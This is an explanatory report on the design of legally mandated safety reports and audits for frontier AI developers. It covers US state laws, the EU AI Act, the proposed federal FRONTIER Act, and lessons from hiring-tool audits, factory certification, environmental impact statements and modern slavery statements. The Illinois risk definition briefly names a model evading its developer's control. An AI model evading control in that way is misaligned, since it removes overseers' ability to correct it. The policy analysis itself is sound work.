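# Design of Mandated AI Safety Audits and Reports

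## What mandated safety reports and audits are, and which laws require them

A mandated AI safety report describes the dangers of a developer's AI models and how the developer manages them. The law requires the developer to publish it or send it to a government office. A mandated AI safety audit is a legally required examination by an outsider of whether the developer's claims are true and whether it does what it promised. The European Union has required safety documentation for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's reporting law took effect on 1 January 2026. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require an annual independent audit of the largest developers, starting in 2028.

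These laws apply to the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several published safety documents before any law required it, but each company decided what to include, and outsiders had few ways to check the documents.

### The vocabulary of auditing

An audit involves three parties. A company makes a claim, for instance that before releasing a model it tested whether the model could help build a biological weapon. An auditor examines the evidence for that claim. A reader who cannot examine the evidence, such as a regulator, a customer or a member of the public, relies on the auditor's conclusion. In ISAE 3000, the international accounting standard for such work, these parties are the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. The company is more commonly called the auditee.

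The auditor also needs criteria, which are the standards or rules for judging what they find. An audit is therefore an examination of an organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion others can rely on. Assurance is the justified confidence that readers gain from the audit, and it comes in degrees. A week spent reading policy documents supports less assurance than six months with access to test records and staff.

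Reports, evaluations, audits and certifications differ in who makes a claim and what supports it. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until tests show that its safeguards stop users from getting help with a biological weapon. In a report, the developer states that it ran the tests and the safeguards held. An evaluation is the testing itself, in which specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model and record how often they succeed. This produces evidence about the model but does not show whether the developer kept its promise. In an audit, the auditor compares the promise with the evidence, checking that the tests took place before release, on the version the developer released, and that the results met the threshold the developer had set. In a certification, a body with recognised authority declares that a product or company meets a published standard, usually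 for a fixed period, and can withdraw the certificate later. None of the four laws described below requires a certificate before a developer releases a model.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that policymakers and practitioners often treat auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable, and so end up with mismatched expectations. For example, some organisations use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave, to discover unforeseen harms, which requires a wide range of testers with few restrictions. Others use it to check one particular safeguard, which requires specialists and a fixed protocol. Bogen suggests asking how specific an assessment's questions are and how independent it is of the developer. Independence depends on who chooses the systems to examine, who sets the questions and who decides whether to publish the findings,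 so an outside firm's assessment can still lack independence if the developer makes these decisions.

Weak evaluations also limit what audits can show. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An auditor may correctly confirm that a developer ran every test it promised to run, even though those tests reveal little about the danger.

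Auditors can be company employees or outsiders. An internal auditor checks the company's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to ensure that staff follow its rules. Internal auditors report to the board instead of to the managers under review. They have access to a great deal of information, but they are still employees of the company they examine.

An external auditor belongs to a separate organisation and signs a conclusion for people outside the company. External auditors are more independent than internal ones, but they see only what the company shows them or the law entitles them to see, and the company usually pays them.

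### Who must do what, and from when

Three US states have enacted laws of this kind: California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) compared the three duty by duty and found that Illinois largely copied the other two, apart from its audit requirement and a few smaller additions.

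The two main documents in the state laws are the frontier AI framework and the transparency report. A frontier AI framework is a standing document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A transparency report covers one model, and the developer must publish the report when releasing that model or a substantially changed version of it.

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The accompanying Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how a provider can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance some other way.

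| Law | Developers covered | Required documents and notices | Outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Framework; transparency report for each model; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | None | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue tests | Same documents; incident reports within 72 hours | None; legislators have proposed one | 1 January 2027 |
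| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same compute and revenue tests | Same documents, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; incident reports within 72 hours; annual disclosure statement | Annual and independent | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | All general-purpose models; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation; for systemic risk, also model evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reports; Code signatories send a safety framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | No annual audit; Code signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by 2 August 2027 |

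The documents also have different readers. The state laws require developers to publish the framework and the transparency report on their websites, with redactions, while model reports under the Code are mainly for a regulator. Developers can give a regulator more sensitive detail than they can publish, but outside researchers then get less information.

From January 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its frontier AI framework, but the state does not require a framework until January 2028. This gap matters less because a developer large enough to fall under the Illinois law will normally already need a framework under California's law.

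From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, the developer must retain an auditor every year to examine its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and reports. The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, and the developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, so the public may not see one until well into 2028 or later.

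### Which developers and which risks

The state laws define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. Illinois counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

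A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Illinois requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report that covers items such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers must also add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, publish a framework and hire an auditor. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Connecticut uses the same two thresholds in its protections for AI whistleblowers, according to Wilson Sonsini.

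Both thresholds are proxies for danger. Their main advantage is that they are easy to check from records the company already keeps. However, a well-funded company with a very capable model and few paying customers would escape the heavier duties.

"Catastrophic risk" sets the subject matter of the reports. The Illinois General Assembly defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

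- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

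Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe California's measure as identical but say New York's has a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Those figures appear in the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025, but the legislature rewrote the law in 2026 using California's terms, so the figures may no longer apply.

This definition excludes harms that many readers would consider serious, so a developer can comply fully with its reporting duties and publish nothing about them. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, none of them would count, because the 50-person test applies to a single incident. On a plain reading, a large cyberattack in which a human hacker directed the model throughout would not count either, because the clause on weapons does not mention cyber weapons and the clause on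 cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight.

### New York's verification bills

New York's law has no audit requirement, but two bills would add one. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced on 15 May, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), dated 29 July, have the same operative text. Each would require a large frontier developer to engage a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would report on whether the developer had complied with its own framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

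The verifier would also have to identify where the framework needs more clarity and detail before anyone can properly assess compliance. This is useful because an auditor who can only mark promises as kept or broken will usually have to mark a vague one as kept. A verifier under these bills could instead report that the promise was too vague to check.

Under the bills, a developer could choose any verifier until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, it could use only verifiers accredited by the state office that administers the RAISE Act. That office would have until 1 July 2028 to write the rules, including how much access developers must give verifiers and the minimum information a verifier's report must contain.

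Both bills went to committee when they were introduced. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026, and a bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in January 2027.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

A federal bill could replace much of this. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They then divided it to avoid sending a single bill through as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety provisions became H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which was introduced on 23 July with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

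The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier models but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue, measured over 36 months. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A company that earned $100 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI development would be subject to the federal bill's heavier duties but not to Illinois's.

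The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Yet the factors it lists for consideration include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing and so are a reason to lower the compute threshold over time.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of outside review. Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess continually whether their safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if, with them in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

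A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass the compliance audit but could still fail the assessment of adequacy. Adequacy is closer to what the public wants to know, but it is much harder to judge because there is no agreed method for weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of mass casualties. A licensed organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily suspend the model's development or use.

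The bill's definitions also differ from those in the Illinois Act. Help with a cyber weapon counts as a route to catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas Illinois counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The most contested part of the bill has been its effect on state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. The federal audit would then have replaced the Illinois one.

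On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns that provision into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would leave developers with several sets of rules, which the industry hoped to avoid. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

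The bill has not become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without fellow sponsor Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little human involvement) and submit to audits of it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

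States are unlikely to wait for a federal standard. In September 2026, California approved two more laws, which set up standards and a registry for AI auditors. Virginia and Connecticut have working groups or pilot programmes. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California bills, although they would prefer a federal standard. BSA, a software trade association, objects that California is setting up an auditing regime while the standards auditors would apply are still being developed.

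### What makes a required document informative

BSA's objection has merit, because the laws specify who must report and when more clearly than what a report must contain. Illinois requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations and cybersecurity. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify how much detail is enough, and it does not direct any agency to do so. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

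One developer might write that it assesses its models for biological weapons risk before release and applies appropriate safeguards. Another might name the tests it will run, the score above which it will withhold a model, and the executive who must sign the decision. Both have described an approach, but an auditor could catch only the second developer breaking its commitments, and a reader of the first document could not tell whether the developer was careful or careless.

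A required document is informative to the extent that a careful developer could truthfully publish it and a careless one could not. The design question is what a law must specify about the report's contents, and about the access and independence of the people who check it, to make the report informative.

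## How an audit or report turns into a formality

Ceremonial compliance means a company meets the visible form of a requirement while the conduct lawmakers wanted to change stays the same. This rarely requires fraud. It can happen even when everyone does their job competently, because each person is responsible for only one part of the process.

### From a safety goal to a file of documents

Suppose legislators want to make it less likely that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. The goal can turn into paperwork in five steps:

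1. The legislators name a goal that is hard to observe. A year without a catastrophe is what anyone would expect from a careful developer and, in most years, from a careless one too.
2. They therefore require something visible, namely a document in which the developer describes how it manages the risk.
3. The company gives the document to its legal or policy staff, whose task is to finish on time, cover every required subject and avoid statements that create liability. Other people test the model and decide when to release it.
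4. The auditor confirms that the document exists, covers the required subjects and agrees with the company's other documents.
5. The regulator, who has few technical staff, accepts the auditor's conclusion and closes the file.

At no point has anyone asked whether the tests could have detected the danger, or whether a bad result would have delayed the release.

An audit or report usually becomes a formality inside the company, when writing the document becomes a separate job from managing the danger. Investigators found this had happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006. Vague legal requirements make it easier for this to happen. The auditor could still discover the problem by asking for the test records and for evidence of how executives used them. An auditor who reads only the finished documents will miss it, and the regulator's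 approval will then make it look as though someone has checked.

### Why organisations separate paperwork from work

Sociologists have studied this separation since the 1970s. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why formal rules and departments continued to spread even though researchers kept finding that the rules did not match what staff did. They argued that organisations adopt such rules and departments partly to look legitimate. A company with a safety department and written safety rules seems responsible to courts, insurers and investors, whether or not the rules prevent accidents. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which an organisation needs to avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

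Following general rules strictly can get in the way of daily work, which is full of exceptions. Organisations cope by keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while letting staff work in whatever way is practical, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They also keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data that would expose the gap between structure and practice. Meyer and Rowan predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection, and that accrediting bodies and government agencies will often go along, because accepting credentials at face value is less disruptive than checking them.

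Organizations have more room for decoupling when outsiders cannot easily judge the results. Customers and governments cannot inspect a high school graduate the way they can inspect a car. AI safety is closer to schooling, since the outcome that matters most is a disaster that has not happened. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would leave less room for decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are worse for society overall. They argued that staff who believe in the organisation's formal commitments may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. It would count against their theory if companies whose safety is hard to observe kept their practice closely aligned with their written procedures without outside pressure. It would also count against it if investors and regulators treated companies no better for having the expected departments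 and documents.

Inspection has multiplied since Meyer and Rowan wrote, although they expected organisations to avoid it. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, popularised the terms "audit explosion" and "audit society" for this growth in 1994. Power argued that auditors cannot examine much of a large organisation's work directly, so they examine its system for controlling that work. The organisation responds by producing more records for them to examine. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information about the work. An auditor might confirm that a hospital logs and reviews every complaint without learning whether patients received good care.

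The idea spread far beyond accounting, as Maltby acknowledges in *There is no such thing as audit society*, a critique of Power's 1994 paper. Power's later work is more moderate. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power describes how audit trails, the records that let an auditor retrace what happened, create the conditions for more auditing. But he also concludes that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may enhance it. The stronger claim, that audits are mostly ritual, would be wrong if audits of control systems regularly led companies to find and fix dangerous practices.

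Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how courts treat compliance paperwork. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, some of which had no real authority. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that organisations, and later judges, came to treat these structures as symbols of compliance. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations subject to a law shape what counts as obeying it.

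*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then examined who won the cases, using a representative sample of federal discrimination opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge treated a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it worked. This is a correlation, and judges may have cited policies most readily in cases that employers would have won anyway. However, the pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so sympathy for employers is an unlikely explanation.

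Edelman's theory would be weaker if judges routinely examined whether such structures worked, or if the structures they accepted turned out to be effective. Some structures are effective. Krieger and colleagues cite research on federal compliance agreements that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. Employers were accountable for these goals, and the number of women and minority managers rose. Diversity training and networking programmes, which are more common, achieved little.

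The theories lead to different remedies because they trace the failure to different sources. If Meyer and Rowan are right that the failure begins inside the company, the priority is to make safety easier to measure. Power's account suggests giving auditors the access and the duty to examine conduct as well as control systems. Edelman's suggests warning courts and regulators not to treat a published safety framework or a clean audit as proof that a developer took care.

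### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is a close precedent for compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each group, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a very low ratio and still comply. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence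 to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in autumn 2023 and look for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified the students' findings and counted 18 employers (5%) that had posted an audit and 13 (3%) that had posted a notice to candidates. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ among other employers.

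The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

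Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A posted ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The state laws on frontier AI largely avoid the problem of scope because their compute and revenue thresholds are easy to check. But like Local Law 144, they set no minimum result.

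*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examined the 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that it found from the law's first 16 months. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers were not posting only flattering results. Missing data was a more serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If all of those applicants had belonged to whichever group the auditor was measuring, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

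About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real hiring, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. Such an audit can't show how the tool treats real people. One auditing firm stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on any point. Only a small share of the defects they identified appeared to violate the city's rules, so an auditor could follow the rules and still produce a report that gave job seekers very little information.

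The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then reviewed how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it.

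Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting conducts Local Law 144 audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. The city's review therefore could not catch an employer that had published nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without such a process, the department has little basis for judging how widespread violations are.

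None of this research measured whether hiring became fairer, so it doesn't show that the law had no effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply. Others may have quietly replaced a biased tool before an auditor could examine it.

### A factory certified weeks before a fire

Many of the weaknesses in New York arose because employers posted nothing or auditors worked from poor data. Factory audits show that a certificate can mislead even when inspectors visit the site and apply a detailed standard. In a social audit, inspectors check a factory's pay, working hours and safety, often because the foreign brands that buy its goods want evidence of decent conditions.

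On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. Weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international labour standard that covers health and safety. RINA had relied on an inspection by a local partner.

A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. That changes who was to blame for the fire, but it does not explain why the workers could not get out. Safety inspections are meant to find obstacles to escape. Better criteria would not have solved this problem, because SA8000 already required safe working conditions. The failure was in applying that standard to the building.

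One disaster illustrates a limit of social audits that also applies to AI audits, though it cannot show how often social audits are wrong. An inspector sees a factory for a day or two, and managers who know the date can prepare. Similarly, an AI auditor who examined a developer's testing once a year, on dates agreed in advance, could see practices that staff abandon for the rest of the year. Factories also commonly pay for their own audits, as AI developers will under the Illinois law.

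### Does a legal duty lower effort?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that making an assessment compulsory can weaken it. He told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that he and his colleagues had concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they conduct an assessment simply to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes in the company.

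Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, worries that a company may run tests to reassure the public without sincerely trying to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

Both could be right, because they apply to different companies. A legal minimum may force a company that would have run an easy test to run a harder one, but it may also give a company a reason to do only what the law requires when it would otherwise have invited a thorough assessment. The overall effect depends on how many companies of each kind there are and how demanding the minimum is.

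Local Law 144 fits O'Shaughnessy's warning, although nobody knows how many employers would have commissioned an audit without it. It is weak evidence against Bauer-Kahan's position, because she was talking about strong requirements, and this law set no minimum result, let employers decide whether it applied to them, and had a regulator that rarely looked for violations. The research on federal compliance agreements supports her position, since employers improved when they were accountable for a specific result.

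Such a requirement is harder to write for AI safety, because catastrophic risk cannot be counted the way the number of women a company promotes can. Specific requirements also go out of date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argued that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year, and proposed a permanent board to keep revising them. If legislators write particular tests into a statute, the legal minimum may become easier to meet and less relevant to the danger with every new model. It is safer for a statute to set requirements that will not go out of date, such as testing a model before its release and recording what the company did about the results, and to leave the choice of tests to a body that can update them.

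### Signs of ceremonial and substantive compliance

Some signs of these failures appear in published documents, while others are visible only to an auditor or regulator with access to company records.

| What to examine | Sign of ceremonial compliance | Sign of substantive compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Staff write the risk assessment after executives have decided to release the model | Executives receive the test results before they decide |
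| Consequences | No finding has ever changed a decision | Findings have delayed a release or led to new safeguards |
| Authority | The safety team can only advise | The safety team can stop a release, or its objections go to the board |
| Evidence | The auditor relies on policies or artificial data | The auditor uses records from the actual system and states what is missing |
| Results | The auditor passes every client on every point | The auditor reports failures and questions it could not resolve |
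| History | Each new report replaces the last one at the same web address | Earlier reports stay public, and the company explains the changes |
| Second examination | Another examiner finds many problems that the auditor missed | Another examiner reaches much the same conclusion |

No single sign shows whether an audit or report has become a formality. An auditor with a few careful clients might honestly pass them all, and a company could delay a release by a week to create a record of caution. A second examination is the hardest of these signs to fake, because the company and its auditor do not control the result. In New York, a second examination of only 32 audits revealed how superficial the city's review had been. Since the frontier laws cover just a few developers, a regulator could check several claims from every developer's audit against the original records each year, without announcing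 which claims it will pick.

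## What happens when a report is required before its content is settled: evidence from other fields

Legislators often require a report before anyone has worked out what a good one contains. The US Congress did this with environmental impact statements in 1969, and the British Parliament with company statements on forced labour in 2015. US state laws on frontier AI do the same. The two older laws have been in force long enough to show who ends up deciding what the reports contain and whether the reports improve.

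### Rules that require a plan, not an outcome

Most safety rules specify either the equipment a company must use or the result it must reach. For example, a government might require a factory to fit a particular filter, or limit its emissions. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) examines a third approach, in which the government requires a company to plan how it will serve a public goal but lets the company choose the methods.

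Large US chemical plants have worked under such a rule since the 1990s. They must list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. Congress added these requirements to the Clean Air Act after more than a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have ended like the Bhopal disaster, as Coglianese and Nash (2006) recount in *Management-Based Strategies*. Regulators could not have written one set of instructions for every plant, because the plants differed too much and their managers knew far more about them than officials did.

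Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is a similar case. Developers keep changing their models and people keep finding new uses for them, so a fixed design rule or a uniform test would soon miss the danger. They cite falls in foodborne illness after US regulators required food companies to plan for contamination. But they warn that good results are never guaranteed, and leave open how demanding and specific the required plan should be.

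A frontier AI framework is a management plan of this kind, and the frontier laws leave the same question open. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that researchers and officials at a Harvard conference doubted that planning rules could give companies enough reason to change. Many thought the biggest environmental improvements required large investments or a different business strategy, which a planning duty alone was unlikely to bring about. Without better incentives or a change in managers' attitudes, companies might set up management systems that made little difference.

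### Who decides what the report contains

When a statute requires a report but leaves its content open, the first companies to file have to guess what to include. Their lawyers look at what competitors have published, because a report that resembles everyone else's is easier to defend than an unusual one. Consultants then sell the same format to companies that file later. If outsiders can sue over a report, judges decide what it should have included. The regulator often writes detailed rules last, when it has many reports to learn from but the industry is already used to its own template.

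This process can produce boilerplate that would be equally true of almost any company. It can also discourage candour. *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (Nash 2012) describes how this happened under the main US law on toxic chemicals, which let regulators restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" but never defined the term. Manufacturers had little idea what standard they had to meet, but they knew that a worrying test result would bring more scrutiny, so they had a reason not to run the test. An AI developer that must publish its risk assessments could have the same reason to avoid testing.

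On the other hand, requiring even a poor report may lead the company to hire specialists and collect data that it never had before, and a regulator can use the first reports to write a better standard. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe two routes to a technical standard. In the United States, industry experts often agree on good practice first, a private standards body writes it down, and the law later refers to it. The European Union often passes a general law first and then asks standards bodies to supply the detail. On both routes, industry employees are heavily represented in these bodies, and the work is slow.

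People disagree about whether standards should come before or after a reporting requirement. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on AI accountability, several trade associations objected that accepted standards did not exist yet, and BSA later made the same objection in California. The agency acknowledged the shortage of standards in *Required Evaluations* (2024), but argued that requiring evaluations, where the risk warrants it, gives people an incentive to build stronger evaluation systems. If the agency is right, the standards may not develop until evaluations are required. The history of four earlier reporting requirements gives each side some support.

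### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in December 1969, requires a federal agency to write a "detailed statement" before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or licensing a power station. The statement must cover five subjects, including the likely effects, any harm the agency cannot avoid, and the alternatives. Congress did not specify how much detail the statement needed. It created a Council on Environmental Quality, but at first the Council could only issue guidelines.

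Some early environmental impact statements were thin. In 1970 the Interior Department wrote an eight-page statement on a road for the planned Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. Environmental groups sued, a court blocked the work, and the department's final statement on the pipeline, issued in 1972, filled several volumes.

The most important early ruling, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), concerned nuclear power. The Commission had an environmental report accompany each licence application through its review, but the officials who held the hearings did not have to consider the report unless somebody raised an environmental objection. A federal appeals court held that the Commission had to weigh environmental harm at every important stage of its decision, whether or not anyone objected. The court thus ruled ceremonial compliance unlawful, although the Act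 did not explicitly require anyone to read the report.

In 1978, nearly nine years after the Act, the Council issued binding regulations based on the experience of the 1970s. The regulations introduced a standard format, an early public stage to decide which issues to study, and a written record explaining the agency's final choice. Statements were normally to be shorter than 150 pages.

Agencies largely ignored the page limit. The Council found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, and a separate review found that agencies took an average of four and a half years to finish one. Agencies had learned that a court could stop a project over a missing topic, but no one had ever lost a case because a statement was too long. Congress put page limits and deadlines into the Act itself in 2023. The content of statements is still in dispute more than 50 years after the Act. In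 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a statement should cover.

The Act's effect on the environment is hard to measure because it applied to every federal agency at once, leaving no comparison group. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, Serge Taylor found that the reporting duty had brought environmental specialists into both agencies, and that the threat of lawsuits gave them influence over engineers and managers. Paul Culhane and colleagues compared forecasts from 29 statements with what later happened and found few that were clearly wrong, partly because so many were vague. The Act also lets an agency choose a harmful option, provided it has studied the harm properly.

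### Modern slavery statements in Britain and Australia

The UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with annual turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement about the steps they have taken to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. The Act lists six topics that a statement "may" include, such as the company's policies, its checks on suppliers and its staff training. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

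The UK government's *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015* reported an estimate that more than a third of eligible companies were breaking the law. Businesses and campaigners generally attributed this, and the poor quality of many statements, to the lack of enforcement and penalties and to confusion about what companies had to report. The government later promised to make the content of statements compulsory. *What potential changes in Australia can tell us about future UK modern*, an article from the banking trade body UK Finance, noted that the law had not changed since and cited research in which one company in ten had published no statement.

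Australia passed its own Act in 2018 and tried to avoid these problems. Companies with annual revenue of at least A$100 million must address seven criteria, including their structure and supply chains, the risks of modern slavery in them, what they are doing about those risks, and how they judge whether it works. The board must approve the statement, and the government publishes it on a central register. Official guidance, the *Commonwealth Modern Slavery Act 2018*, explains the criteria in 96 pages.

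The Australian Act, however, had no penalties. According to the Parliament of Australia's digest of the bill, campaign groups and opposition parties objected that companies could therefore treat the mandatory requirements as voluntary. The bill also did not require the government to list the companies that had to report, so outsiders would struggle to identify those that had failed to do so.

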